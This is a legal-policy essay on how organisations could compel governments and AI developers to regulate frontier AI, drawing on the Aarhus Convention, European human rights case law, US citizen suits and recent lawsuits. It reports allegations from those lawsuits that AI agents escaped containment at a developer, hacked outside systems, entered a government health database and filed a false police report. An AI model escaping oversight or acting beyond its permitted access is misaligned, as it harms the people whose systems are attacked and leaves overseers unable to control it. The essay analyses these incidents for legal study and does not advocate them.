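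The treaty has no equivalent of the Aarhus Compliance Committee. Governments report to a conference of the parties, and organisations cannot file complaints with it. The treaty may still help claimants indirectly, because the Strasbourg court could use it, if it is widely ratified, as it used the Aarhus Convention in *KlimaSeniorinnen*.

### The duty to regulate dangerous activities

The European Convention on Human Rights already imposes a stronger duty. In April 1993 methane exploded at a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul, burying nearby slum housing and killing 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities of this danger two years earlier. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Turkey had violated the right to life, and held that a state must regulate the licensing, operation, security and supervision of dangerous activities, whether public or private.

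The Council of Europe's *Positive obligations under the ECHR and the ESC*, part of its handbook on human rights and AI, applies this case law to companies that develop or use AI. It states that governments should protect people at every stage of an AI system's life through effective regulation and oversight, and by requiring companies to carry out human rights checks. Governments may be responsible if they knew or should have known of a real risk and failed to take reasonable measures that had a real prospect of preventing or reducing the harm. They may also have to warn the public, including about dangers that have not yet materialised.

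Another chapter, the Council of Europe's *The European Convention on Human Rights and The European Social Charter*, cites the court's statement that a state claiming a "pioneer role" in a new technology bears special responsibility for balancing its benefits against people's rights. A claimant could use this against a government that boasts of hosting leading AI laboratories. But the case was about British police keeping the DNA of people who had not been convicted, so it concerned the state's own use of a technology. Extending the responsibility to supervising private developers seems reasonable, though the court has not done so.

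The handbook is guidance and does not bind the court. Its examples of what a state might fail to address are algorithmic bias and opaque decisions, which are quite different from an engineered pandemic or the loss of control over an AI system. It also says that states usually have wide discretion over how to protect people, but suggests that serious risks would narrow that discretion considerably.

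Scientific uncertainty would not necessarily defeat a claim. In *Tătar v Romania* (2009), a father and son complained about a gold mine near their home that used cyanide and had spilled some in a major accident. They could not prove that the cyanide had made the son's asthma worse. The court nevertheless found a violation of the right to private and family life, because the authorities had not properly assessed the risks or informed residents. By analogy, the safest claim about frontier AI would be that a government had never seriously investigated the danger. A judge could decide that more easily than whether the government should have banned a particular model.

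Individuals can bring such a claim in Strasbourg if they qualify as victims. After *Cannavacciuolo*, an association probably could not bring it for them. National courts may be more open to claims by organisations. A Dutch foundation, for instance, could try to invoke the right to life on behalf of the whole population, as Urgenda did.

### Collective complaints under the Social Charter

The handbook also covers the European Social Charter, a companion treaty on rights such as health, housing and fair working conditions. The Charter's complaints procedure receives less attention than the Strasbourg court but is more useful to organisations. Approved international organisations and trade unions can complain to the European Committee of Social Rights about a state's law or practice in general, without identifying a victim or going to the national courts first.

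The Greek Marangopoulos Foundation for Human Rights used this procedure to complain about pollution from lignite mining and power stations. The Committee reasoned that a state is responsible even if it is not the operator and has "simply failed" to stop violations in its role as regulator. It later found that Greece had violated the right to health.

An organisation could make a similar complaint about AI, but only against the third or so of Council of Europe members that have accepted the procedure. The Committee cannot order a government to do anything, and the complaint would have to concern a right in the Charter, most likely the right to health. That right may not cover a danger that has injured nobody. Still, this procedure comes closer than any other in Europe to letting an organisation challenge, in its own name, a state's failure to regulate frontier AI.

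### Precaution and the right to life

A more ambitious theory would extend the duty beyond Europe. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction.

Druzin and colleagues combine the right to life with the precautionary principle. The right to life includes a positive obligation to protect people. The precautionary principle holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures when delay may have irreversible consequences. Druzin and colleagues accept that scientists disagree about how likely AI is to cause human extinction, but they say it is generally agreed that the probability is above zero. If precaution is a general principle of international law, as they maintain, the right to life obliges states to act before the experts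 agree.

**Foreseeability** is the part of the argument that has strengthened most since it was first made. The United Nations Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main global treaty on civil and political rights, interprets the right to life as covering reasonably foreseeable threats. A probability above zero is not enough to meet that standard, because almost any activity has some chance of ending in disaster. But governments now have much more specific warnings, and none could credibly claim to have heard nothing. In November 2026, four American non-profits filed a complaint that cites a public estimate by Anthropic's chief executive of a 25% chance that the future of AI will go "really, really badly". It also quotes Anthropic's stock market filing, which warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

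Agents that hack outside organisations show that developers can lose control of a system temporarily, but that is still only indirect evidence that they could lose it permanently. A government might also argue that it has time to prevent the harm. In 2022 the Human Rights Committee found that Australia had done too little to protect Torres Strait Islanders' homes and culture from rising seas, but it did not find a violation of the right to life, partly because the authorities still had ten to fifteen years to act. Some developers expect dangerous AI systems much sooner than that.

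The precautionary principle is designed for uncertainty, so uncertainty among experts does not by itself defeat the argument. The principle's legal status is less secure. In 2011 an international tribunal on the law of the sea noted a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, which is weaker than saying it already binds every state. The argument also depends heavily on the size of the harm. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected 80 million deaths, and anyone who reasons this way will want strong regulation even if the probability is very low. Human rights judges usually ask instead whether officials knew of a real risk and what they could reasonably have done about it.

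The greatest difficulty is setting the **standard of conduct**, meaning what a state must do to meet its duty. The Turkish authorities could have vented the methane, and climate claimants can point to emission targets and an agreed limit on warming. For frontier AI, the proposed remedies range from better incident reporting to a halt on development, and reasonable specialists disagree widely about which to adopt. A general duty of care leaves that choice largely to governments. A court could find that a state had breached the duty by doing nothing, but it would find it much harder to rule that the EU must recall a model instead of asking its developer more questions.

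The precautionary argument therefore supports the view that a state should at least study the danger, require developers to test for it and report incidents, and keep the power to intervene. Druzin and colleagues wrote that existing rules dealt only with narrower problems such as privacy and consumer safety. This is less true in the EU now that the AI Office can enforce its rules, because the accompanying code of practice requires developers who sign it to assess the risk of losing control of a model.

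Only individuals who claim to be victims can complain to the Human Rights Committee, so an organisation could not bring this argument there in its own name. Complaints are also limited to states that have accepted the procedure, which the United States has not. The Committee's conclusions are not strictly binding. The argument is likely to be most useful in a national court that already lets organisations rely on human rights treaties.

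### The United States: promises and attorneys general

Many of the leading AI developers are American, and US constitutional law provides very little basis for forcing the government to regulate them. In *DeShaney v. Winnebago County* (1989), the Supreme Court held that the Due Process Clause does not generally oblige the state to protect people from private violence. A claimant therefore cannot easily argue, as one could at the European Court of Human Rights, that the government's failure to legislate violates the right to life.

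The federal government has relied heavily on voluntary commitments, beginning with promises about safety testing that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023. Outsiders normally cannot enforce such a promise unless the company misled its customers about keeping it. Companies can also be sued for cooperating with each other. In September 2026, AI users in Florida and California sued four developers for publicly agreeing to "pace the frontier", meaning to slow down together. Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'* reports that the users allege an illegal restraint of competition.

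States have gone further. California's SB 53, a 2025 statute, requires the largest frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties under the statute, so an organisation cannot sue for them if the attorney general decides not to. An Illinois law expressly covers the development of models as well as their release, according to Huxiu, but the main disclosure duties in both states begin when a developer deploys a model.

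### The non-profits' lawsuit in California

Organisations that want to sue have therefore looked for a law with a wider right of action. On 12 November 2026 four non-profits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. When Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) appeared the next day, the companies had not responded and no judge had ruled.

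Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with the escape at OpenAI, which it says involved hundreds of agents and went unnoticed for days. It alleges that AI agents also tried to hack a university's digital library, entered an Australian government healthcare database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The plaintiffs argue that the companies know they have no reliable way to control their models. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), they want the court to bar the companies from developing or deploying more capable systems, and to stop AI from running research into such systems by itself.

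California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices. It used to allow anyone to sue on behalf of the general public, which made it a true *actio popularis*. Some lawyers abused this by threatening small businesses over trivial violations and collecting settlements. In 2004 the state's voters approved Proposition 64, which requires private claimants to have suffered an injury in fact and "lost money or property" as a result of the practice. Public prosecutors do not have to meet this requirement.

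Organisations can meet this requirement before any catastrophe occurs. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that a doctors' association had lost money or property when its staff spent working time countering an insurer's policy that threatened its mission. The cost of preparing the lawsuit does not count. The non-profits could therefore rely on staff time spent responding to the companies' conduct, for example by advising schools or parents about dangerous models. Their standing would then depend on their own staff costs, however serious the risk to the public. They cannot rely on their members' losses, as many American associations can, because Proposition 64 requires representative claims to proceed as class actions.

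Once in court, the plaintiffs face a difficulty that also arises under Article 9(3), because a practice is "unlawful" only if it breaks another law. Hacking into a database may well do so. Bot Mutiny reports that the complaint also lists the development of superintelligence and of AI that improves itself, but no California statute expressly forbids either. The plaintiffs can also argue that a practice is "unfair", which some courts decide by weighing its harm against its usefulness. But California judges may refuse an injunction that would draw them into complex economic policy, and a freeze on an entire industry is a very strong candidate for refusal. An order to contain test systems properly would follow more naturally from the incidents the complaint describes.

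The lawsuit includes no claims against California or the federal government. If it succeeds, the court will restrain the companies without deciding whether either government should have regulated them. The case is therefore closer to Article 9(3)'s provision on private polluters than to *Urgenda*.

### Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 and asked for a similarly drastic order. Tech Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman as States Open New Front* (2026) describes ten claims under consumer protection law and an attempt to hold the company's chief executive personally liable. Dickerson's *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court* (2026) reports that a federal judge returned the case to the state courts in September.

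Two weeks later Uthmeier asked the state court for an injunction. It would stop OpenAI from developing models without third-party safeguards and from offering ChatGPT to minors (Law360, *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). His request cites AI systems that hacked outside servers and government websites, sometimes without OpenAI's knowledge (Sutton, 2026, *Florida Attorney General seeks emergency order to restrict ChatGPT*).

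The Florida and California cases rely on much the same events and on laws written for ordinary commercial misconduct. They differ mainly in who is suing. An attorney general sues for the public and does not have to count lost staff hours, so Uthmeier can get to the substance more easily than the non-profits. Florida is also asking for somewhat less, because OpenAI could continue developing models if it accepted outside safeguards. But an elected official decides whether to bring or settle such a case. Residents of a state whose attorney general is not interested in AI gain nothing from that power, and the cases that do go ahead may reflect what voters notice, such as harm to children, more than what experts fear.

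The following table compares what each source of law requires of the state and who can enforce it.

| Source of law | What the state must do | Who can enforce it | Whether an organisation can sue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on general-purpose models | The Commission supervises developers but has wide discretion over when to act | The Commission, against developers | Hardly ever against the Commission; approved consumer bodies may be able to sue a developer |
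| EU AI Act, rules on AI systems | Authorities must take complaints into account | Mostly national authorities | Anyone can complain; access to court depends largely on national law |
| Council of Europe AI treaty | Assess and reduce risks to human rights; provide remedies | The parties, through reports and a conference | No |
| European Convention on Human Rights | Regulate and supervise dangerous activities; inform the public | The Strasbourg court and national courts | Not for others in Strasbourg under the current rule on AI-like risks; possible in some countries, such as the Netherlands |
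| European Social Charter | Protect health, including by regulating companies | European Committee of Social Rights | Approved organisations can complain without a victim, but only against some states and without a binding order |
| Right to life in global human rights law | Protect people from reasonably foreseeable threats; whether precaution adds to this is disputed | UN Human Rights Committee and some national courts | Not before the Committee in its own name |
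| California's SB 53 | No duty on the state to sue; developers must publish plans and report incidents | The attorney general | Not for the penalties |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | None; it regulates businesses | Public prosecutors and private claimants who have lost money or property | Yes, against companies, if it has suffered such a loss |
| Florida's consumer protection law, as used against OpenAI | None; it regulates businesses | The attorney general, in this case | The state's lawsuit does not depend on an organisation's standing |

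## What an Aarhus-style treaty on AI would need

Most laws that oblige governments to act on AI leave enforcement to governments. A treaty modelled on Aarhus could give civil society organisations a part in enforcement. *Beyond the individual* (Smuha, 2021) made a similar proposal while the EU's AI Act was still a draft, using environmental law as a model for dealing with the harm AI can do to society as a whole. It recommended impact assessments open to public comment, independent monitoring of AI's effects, and rights to information, participation and access to justice that would not depend on showing individual harm.

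### Why procedure alone adds little

Suppose two countries ratify a treaty that copies Article 9(3) but replaces "the environment" with "the safety of frontier AI". One requires developers by statute to report serious incidents within 15 days, and the other has no AI law. In the first country, an organisation can go to court if the regulator ignores a developer's failure to report. In the second, an organisation has the same right to sue but cannot bring such a case, because there is no AI law for the developer or regulator to breach.

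As Pánovics notes in *The Aarhus Convention Model*, Aarhus is procedural, which worked because its parties already had plenty of environmental law. A purely procedural AI treaty would also give countries a reason not to regulate AI, since a country without an AI law could ratify with almost no consequences, while a country with one would expose its regulator to more lawsuits with each new rule.

Such a treaty would still have some value, because people can request information or comment on draft rules without alleging a breach. But authorities can disclose only the information they hold. Article 5 of the *1998 Aarhus Convention on Access to Information, Public Participation in Decision-Making* (Centre for International Law, 1998) addresses this by requiring each party to set up mandatory systems that give authorities an adequate flow of information about activities that may significantly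 affect the environment. An AI treaty would need a similar provision, which would amount to a substantive duty to make developers report.

The other duties could also be modest, as long as they were precise enough for a judge to recognise a breach. By a fixed date, each party might have to:

- require developers of models above a stated size to assess specified dangers before they use a model internally or release it;
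- require developers to report serious incidents within a set number of days;
- give an independent authority the power to inspect developers and suspend a model;
- oblige that authority to issue a reasoned decision on every assessment.

A duty on authorities to decide and give reasons would help claimants most. Under the EU's AI Act the Commission "may" act, so there is often no decision to challenge. With this duty in place, a court can check whether the authority decided and gave reasons, and the court does not have to say how safe a model should be.

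If parliament failed to act by the fixed date, the state would clearly have breached the treaty. Few national courts would order parliament to legislate, but an international committee could declare the breach.

### Four possible legal forms

Governments could amend the Aarhus Convention itself. In its *Joint written submission* (2023) to the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, the Aarhus Convention secretariat points out that any member of the United Nations may join the treaty, although people sometimes mistake it for a regional one. China would need the approval of the Meeting of the Parties, but the United States would not, because it is a member of UNECE.

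An amendment to the main text takes effect only after three-quarters of the parties have ratified it, which took almost twenty years for the amendment on genetically modified organisms. The annexes are easier to change. A change binds every party that has not objected within twelve months of being notified, unless more than a third have objected. A government might therefore propose adding the training of large AI models to Annex I, the list of activities whose permits require public participation. This would probably fail, because the annex applies when an authority decides whether to permit an activity, and developers generally need no permit to train a model. Other parties could also object that the danger from AI has too little to do with the environment. Even if the parties amended Article 9(3), claimants could enforce only whatever AI law their own country had. The parties' next regular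 meeting is not until 2029, according to Barritt and Leino-Sandberg.

A protocol to the Council of Europe's AI treaty could build on the duty that treaty already places on states to assess and reduce risks to human rights. The Council of Europe (2024) anticipated in the treaty's preamble that "further instruments" might supplement it. A protocol would also be easier to bring into force than an amendment, which every party must accept. It could set its own number of required ratifications and bind only the states that chose to join.

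However, the protocol could hardly take effect before the treaty does. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories but only one of the five necessary ratifications, by the EU in May 2026. Countries outside the Council of Europe may also join if they helped draft the treaty. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) names Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay, of which Uruguay has signed. China did not take part in the drafting, so it could join only if all the parties agreed to invite it.

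Claimants' rights under a protocol would also vary from place to place, and the duties they could enforce against companies might be fairly clear in one country and almost absent in another. The EU has declared that it will apply the treaty to companies through the AI Act, so claimants there would mostly be enforcing the Act. Norway has promised to apply the treaty's own obligations to companies, while Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures".

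A new treaty on information, participation and access to justice in AI would avoid these inherited limits. Its drafters could open it to every state and let it enter into force after a few ratifications (Aarhus needed sixteen). But if they copied only Aarhus's procedures, claimants would again depend on national law, so a new treaty makes sense mainly if it includes the minimum duties.

The last option is to put an access-to-justice clause in a treaty that limits frontier AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes an illustrative draft of a treaty limiting frontier AI. The draft would oblige each party to "prohibit and prevent" the development of superintelligence, defined as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ calculations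 and require approval and monitoring for runs above 10²². It would also ban clusters equivalent to more than 16 Nvidia H100s (top-end AI chips) outside monitored facilities.

Of the four options, limits like these would give claimants the clearest duty to enforce. A judge could compare an approved training run with the legal maximum, much as judges compare a factory's discharge with its permit. By Scher and colleagues' figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the proposed maximum to train. But they acknowledge that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Although they want as many countries as possible to join, their plan could not work without both the United States and China, however many others ratified it. Those two countries would initially form the governing council, and each could veto decisions.

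The EU's experience suggests that governments may accept a specific right to sue more readily than a general one. According to *Access to Justice in Environmental Matters in the EU Legal Order*, member states' reluctance prevented a general directive on Article 9(3), but since 2017 the EU has included access-to-justice provisions in several laws on specific environmental subjects. The comparison with a treaty is imperfect because the EU can usually pass environmental laws over the objections of a few members. A protocol seems the most realistic option for Europe, but only a treaty that set limits would give claimants a duty to enforce that matched the gravest risks.

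### What Latin America and the Caribbean copied

The Escazú Agreement shows that other countries can adopt the Aarhus model. Latin American and Caribbean governments agreed its text in March 2018, and it entered into force in April 2021. It kept the three rights and has a committee to support compliance. Elected representatives of the public take part in its meetings.

FARN's *Escazú Agreement COP4* describes the agreement as the first treaty to explicitly recognise the need to protect environmental defenders, people who face threats because of their campaigning. The Aarhus Convention already banned harassing them, but its parties did not create a special rapporteur to protect them until October 2021.

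Another change, more relevant to AI, is in Article 8 of the Escazú Agreement, which covers decisions and omissions that could harm the environment as well as those that break environmental law. On paper, a claimant does not always have to show that a law was broken. A judge would still need some standard for deciding how much harm is too much, so the wording only partly solves the problem of the missing duty.

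Only the 33 countries of Latin America and the Caribbean may join the Escazú Agreement. *COP 4 of the Escazú Agreement Approves Key Decisions* (2026), a press release from ECLAC, the United Nations commission that runs the treaty's secretariat, listed 24 signatories and 19 parties in April 2026. Argentina, Chile, Colombia and Mexico had joined, but Costa Rica and Brazil, the region's largest country, had not.

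The parties spent their first meetings mostly setting up institutions. According to Landmark Chambers' *The Fourth Meeting of the Conference of the Parties*, they turned to implementing the treaty at their meeting in the Bahamas in April 2026. They created a working group on access to justice, and the secretariat presented a study of public participation in environmental assessments in 26 countries. About 53% of these countries required disclosure of technical parts of the assessments, but only 23% had a framework for telling people how, when or where to take part. Fewer than 40% systematically regulated when people would learn what happened to their comments. The study included countries that have not joined the treaty, so these figures describe the region's laws rather than the treaty's effects.

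The Escazú Agreement extended the Aarhus model to a new region, but it still dealt with the environment, and its parties already had environmental permits and pollution laws for claimants to enforce. The agreement is therefore good evidence that governments outside Europe will accept these procedures, but much weaker evidence that the procedures would achieve anything in countries with no AI law.

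### An illustrative text

The italicized clauses below are illustrations and do not come from any official draft. They assume a new treaty that contains the minimum duties, though most would also work in a protocol.

**Qualifying organisations.** *A non-profit organisation has standing if its statutes include protecting the public from the risks of AI, it has been active for at least two years, and no government or AI developer controls it.*

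The two-year period comes from the EU's rules on internal review. A longer period or a large minimum membership would exclude many groups because the field is so young. Unlike Aarhus, the clause guarantees standing for every type of claim, and unlike the Strasbourg test, it does not require an organisation to represent anyone. The ban on outside control is meant to stop a developer from using a friendly group to attack a competitor. Judges might find the ban hard to apply, for example if a group's main donor owned shares in an AI company.

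**Reviewable acts and omissions.** *A qualifying organisation may ask a court to review any act or omission by a public authority or developer that breaches the minimum duties in this treaty or national law on the safety of frontier AI. Missing a legal deadline for adopting a rule counts as an omission.*

The reference to the treaty's own duties fills the gap that copying Article 9(3) would leave. In some countries judges can apply a sufficiently clear treaty provision directly, but in others, such as the United Kingdom, parliament must first make it part of national law. The parties would therefore have to promise to put the treaty's duties into national law where this is needed.

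Aarhus-style lawsuits may also be too slow. In the time a German court takes to decide a challenge to a motorway, a developer may replace the disputed model several times. The treaty would need to set short deadlines for the authority's decisions and allow courts to make interim orders. A judge could, for instance, stop a developer from releasing a model until the authority had considered the model's safety assessment.

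**Access to safety information.** *Anyone may request the safety assessments, test results and incident reports that an authority holds, without giving a reason. The authority may withhold passages that would help someone cause serious harm, but must release the rest.*

An AI treaty could follow Aarhus in requiring authorities to release whatever they can separate from the confidential parts of a document. Aarhus also prevents companies from using commercial confidentiality to hide emissions data that matter for protecting the environment, and an AI treaty could treat incident reports the same way. Some secrecy would be justified, because a test report may explain how testers got a model to give instructions for a weapon. A judge could read the disputed passages in private.

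Drafters should not copy every Aarhus exception to disclosure. One lets an authority withhold information to protect the interests of a company that supplied it voluntarily, could not have been legally required to do so, and objects to its release. In a country that relies on voluntary safety commitments, this exception could cover most of what the government knows about frontier models, a problem that mandatory reporting would remove.

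Aarhus also requires authorities to warn people immediately of an imminent threat and tell them what they need to know to protect themselves. If an AI agent escaped and began breaking into computer networks, an equivalent rule would require the authority to warn other likely targets. Employees are often the first to know of such an incident, so the treaty should extend Aarhus's protection of environmental defenders to staff who report one.

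**Complaints from the public.** *Anyone may complain to an independent committee that a party has breached this treaty, including by failing to pass a law that it requires. The committee's findings stand unless three-quarters of the parties reject them within six months.*

The Aarhus Convention only requires its parties to set up a "non-confrontational, non-judicial and consultative" procedure, which may include complaints from the public. Its Compliance Committee can hear such complaints because the parties chose to allow them after the treaty was in force. Negotiators of an AI treaty could not count on the parties agreeing to this later, so they should establish the committee in the treaty itself. The rule on rejection would prevent a party from postponing findings against it for years, as the EU did. The treaty should also bar serving officials from the committee and make contributions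 to its budget compulsory. Scher and colleagues' draft requires contributions, but only from members of the governing council.

**Claimants from other countries.** *Each party shall give claimants the same rights regardless of their nationality, residence or place of registration.*

Aarhus has a similar rule, and its Compliance Committee has found that people outside a country are entitled to treatment no less favourable than those inside it. The rule would be especially valuable for AI, because a few countries host the leading developers while the risks extend everywhere. An organisation in Nairobi could challenge the British regulator on the same terms as one in London. Reserving this right for organisations from countries that had joined might encourage more countries to ratify, but it would exclude many people who have no vote in the countries where companies develop the models.

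### Would enough states join?

A treaty without the United States and China would miss most frontier AI development. Neither country has joined Aarhus or ratified the Council of Europe's AI treaty. The treaty could still work wherever developers sell their models. If a party requires a safety assessment before a model enters its market, an organisation can hold the regulator to that rule even if the company trained the model in California or Beijing. But the treaty would not cover accidents during training or internal use in a country that hasn't joined. Its members also could not slow the overall pace of development by themselves. Scher and colleagues estimate that even a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up.

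Governments might also use security exemptions like those in the Council of Europe's AI treaty to avoid their obligations. Armed forces use many of the same models as the public, so a government could stretch such an exemption to cover almost any of them. Aarhus has narrower exemptions. Governments can refuse to release information if disclosure would harm defence or public security, and can exempt defence projects from consultation case by case. An AI treaty could similarly exempt only military uses of a model and still cover the commercial version. But judges tend to defer to governments on security, so claimants would probably still lose some of the most important disputes over information.

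The prospect of lawsuits may discourage ratification. The negotiators of the Council of Europe's treaty seem to have had similar concerns. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the first drafts regulated companies directly and gave people rights to see relevant records, to have a human review a decision and to know when they were dealing with an AI system. The negotiators had removed all of this by July 2023. A preparatory study had pointed out that states would be more willing to join a treaty of broad principles than one with detailed obligations. The governments' positions are confidential, so it is unclear who insisted on the changes.

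These concessions have not yet brought many ratifications. The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) reports only one, by the EU. Aarhus and Escazú, which both include access to justice, each entered into force a little over three years after adoption. The comparison is rough, because governments probably regard AI as more sensitive than environmental procedure, but it suggests that removing rights from a treaty is not enough to persuade states to ratify it.

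*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) argues that states will want a way out of an AI treaty because their view of the risks may change quickly, and that they are more likely to break a treaty that restricts their sovereignty too much. Finke recommends allowing withdrawal in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. Aarhus lets a party leave on 90 days' notice after three years of membership. Negotiators could also make the right to sue optional, as the European Social Charter does with collective complaints, but the governments most in need of scrutiny would be the least likely to accept that right.

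That disadvantage is probably worth accepting in a treaty that limits frontier AI. Independent organisations have far more freedom to sue in the United States than in China, so American officials would expect to face most of the lawsuits and might reject the whole treaty because of them. The limits could not work without both countries, but good enough inspections could make lawsuits unnecessary.

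## What a national right of action over AI would need

Without waiting for a treaty, a national legislature can write a duty and the right to enforce it into the same statute, which removes the main weakness of copying Aarhus. Environmental law offers two models for such a right of action: the association suit, used in Germany and many other European countries, and the citizen suit in American pollution statutes.

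### Association suits and citizen suits

Once a German environmental organisation has official recognition, it can sue repeatedly. Germany's *Act Concerning Supplemental Provisions on Appeals in Environmental Matters* (2006), in the environment ministry's English translation, lets a recognised association challenge certain decisions, or an authority's failure to take them, "without obligation to assert a violation of its own rights". The association must argue that the authority broke a relevant law and that the matter falls within the association's field of work.

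In the United States, "any person" can bring a citizen suit, but only over certain wrongs. Under the Clean Air Act, printed in GovInfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, a claimant can sue a polluter that exceeds a limit, or the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for failing to perform a duty that is "not discretionary", meaning one the agency must perform. The Clean Water Act, also on GovInfo, uses almost the same words.

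The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, used the water provision in 1973. Congress had told the EPA to publish guidelines limiting industrial discharges, and the agency had not done so. OpenJurist's *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. E Train* records that a district court granted the group relief. The group did not have to argue about how clean the rivers should be, because the statute required the guidelines. But the appeal court accepted that judges may give a regulator more time if it shows that it cannot do the work properly by the deadline.

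Claimants in U.S. citizen suits must usually warn the regulator 60 days before they sue. The Department of Justice has described these suits as a supplement to the government's own enforcement, and the notice period gives officials a chance to act first. Courts apply the notice requirement strictly. In *Hallstrom v. Tillamook County* (1989), dairy farmers lost a judgment they had won over pollution from a neighbouring landfill because they had warned the county but not the state and federal regulators before suing.

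| | German association suit | Citizen suit under the Clean Air Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who may sue | Recognised non-profit associations | Any person who also meets the constitutional test of injury |
| Failures by the regulator | Not taking a decision of a listed kind | Not performing a mandatory duty, or delaying unreasonably |
| Notice before suing | No fixed period in the Act | 60 days, or 180 days for unreasonable delay |
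| Deadline for suing over a missing decision | One year after the association knew, or could have known, of it | None in the citizen-suit section |
| Legal costs | The loser normally pays | The court may award costs to any party, including fees for lawyers and experts |

### Lujan and the injury requirement

The American right is narrower than "any person" suggests. The Endangered Species Act requires federal agencies to consult the Interior or Commerce Department about projects that could threaten listed species. In 1986 the government limited this requirement to projects in the United States and on the high seas, and wildlife organisations sued. Two of their members had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka, where American agencies were helping to fund development projects that might harm rare animals. Both hoped to return but had no date in mind.

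In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court ruled against the environmental group. Claimants in federal court must show a concrete injury that has happened or is imminent, that the defendant's conduct caused it, and that a judgment would likely remedy it. A member's vague intention to see elephants again did not make the injury imminent. Four justices also doubted that a judgment would help, partly because an American agency supplied less than 10% of the money for the Sri Lankan project at issue.

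The organisations argued that Congress had given everyone a right to have the agencies consult, so the lack of consultation was itself an injury. The Court rejected this too. The Constitution requires the President to ensure that the laws are "faithfully executed", and the majority reasoned that a statute allowing every citizen to enforce them would transfer this task to the courts. The Federal Judicial Center's *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* summarises the result as a bar on any "general right to sue an agency for violating the law". Congress therefore could not presume that an AI safety organisation has an interest, as Article 9(2) of the Aarhus Convention does for environmental groups.

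The injury requirement is a strange way to protect the President's role. Justice Kennedy, who agreed with the result, conceded that requiring the two members to have airline tickets might seem trivial. With tickets, they might have had standing, and the court would have interfered with the executive just as much.

*Lujan* leaves Congress some room to grant rights to sue. Under the majority opinion, someone who lives beside the site of a planned dam can sue if the agency omits a required environmental study, but someone at the other end of the country cannot. The neighbour need not show that the study would have stopped the dam, because the procedure protects a concrete interest. Justice Kennedy added that Congress may define new injuries and chains of causation, as long as it identifies the injury and the class of people who may sue (Casebriefs' *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife*). His opinion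 matters because the majority needed either his vote or that of Justice Souter, who joined him. State courts are not bound by the federal test, so a state legislature could let more people sue.

### Who qualifies, and which failures count

Outside the American federal courts, a legislature can choose between letting anyone sue and letting only approved organisations sue. Open access is simple and avoids disputes about credentials, but it lets in people with no knowledge of the subject and companies that want to obstruct a rival. An approval system lets the regulator and the judges know in advance which organisations may sue. It also gives the government some power over who may challenge it, so the criteria should be objective and organisations should be able to appeal a refusal.

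Germany lets an association sue while its application for approval is pending, provided it already meets the criteria and did not cause the delay. An AI statute could copy that rule.

Approval also helps with the fear that a developer will pay friendly organisations to sue over its rivals' releases but never its own. Requiring organisations to be non-profit does not prevent this, since a company can donate to a non-profit. A better rule would make claimants disclose their large donors and who is paying for the case. A court could also ask the authorities to check a doubtful association, as under Germany's 2026 reform. The Bundestag text applies any loss of recognition only to later lawsuits, so a defendant cannot use the check to stall the current one. Environmental lawsuits are a poor guide to how common the problem would be, because a few AI companies compete much more directly than most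 defendants in those cases. Even a claimant with bad motives may be right that the regulator broke the law, and a court should not excuse the breach because correcting it benefits a competitor.

The legislature must also decide whether to list the failures an organisation can challenge or use a general clause covering every duty in the statute. A list gives companies more certainty, but it goes out of date. After the Court of Justice ruled in November 2022 that associations could challenge the approval of Volkswagen's software, the Bundestag took more than three and a half years to pass a law adding product approvals to the German list. The Bundesrat's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Umwelt-Rechtsbehelfsgesetzes und weiterer umweltrechtlicher Vorschriften* (2026) shows that the government intended its bill to implement that ruling. As UfU notes, the statute still has a closed list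 instead of a general clause. Taking years to update a list is far too slow for AI, so a general clause is the better choice.

Critics will object that a general clause would encourage judges to make AI policy. The American rule limiting suits to mandatory duties is a good answer, because a judge who orders a regulator to do what it "shall" do under the statute is carrying out the legislature's policy. But a government that dislikes lawsuits can avoid them by writing "may" instead of "shall", leaving the public with nothing to enforce. One compromise is to let organisations challenge a discretionary refusal too, but only on the ground that the regulator gave no adequate reasons or ignored relevant evidence.

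Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022) argue in *A relationship and not a thing* that when a regulator and the companies deal only with each other, the regulator's priorities drift towards those of the companies. Giving organisations this role would help counter that drift, because the public could also go to court. This seems especially relevant to frontier AI, where a regulator may see the same few developers every week.

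### Review, experts and secret evidence

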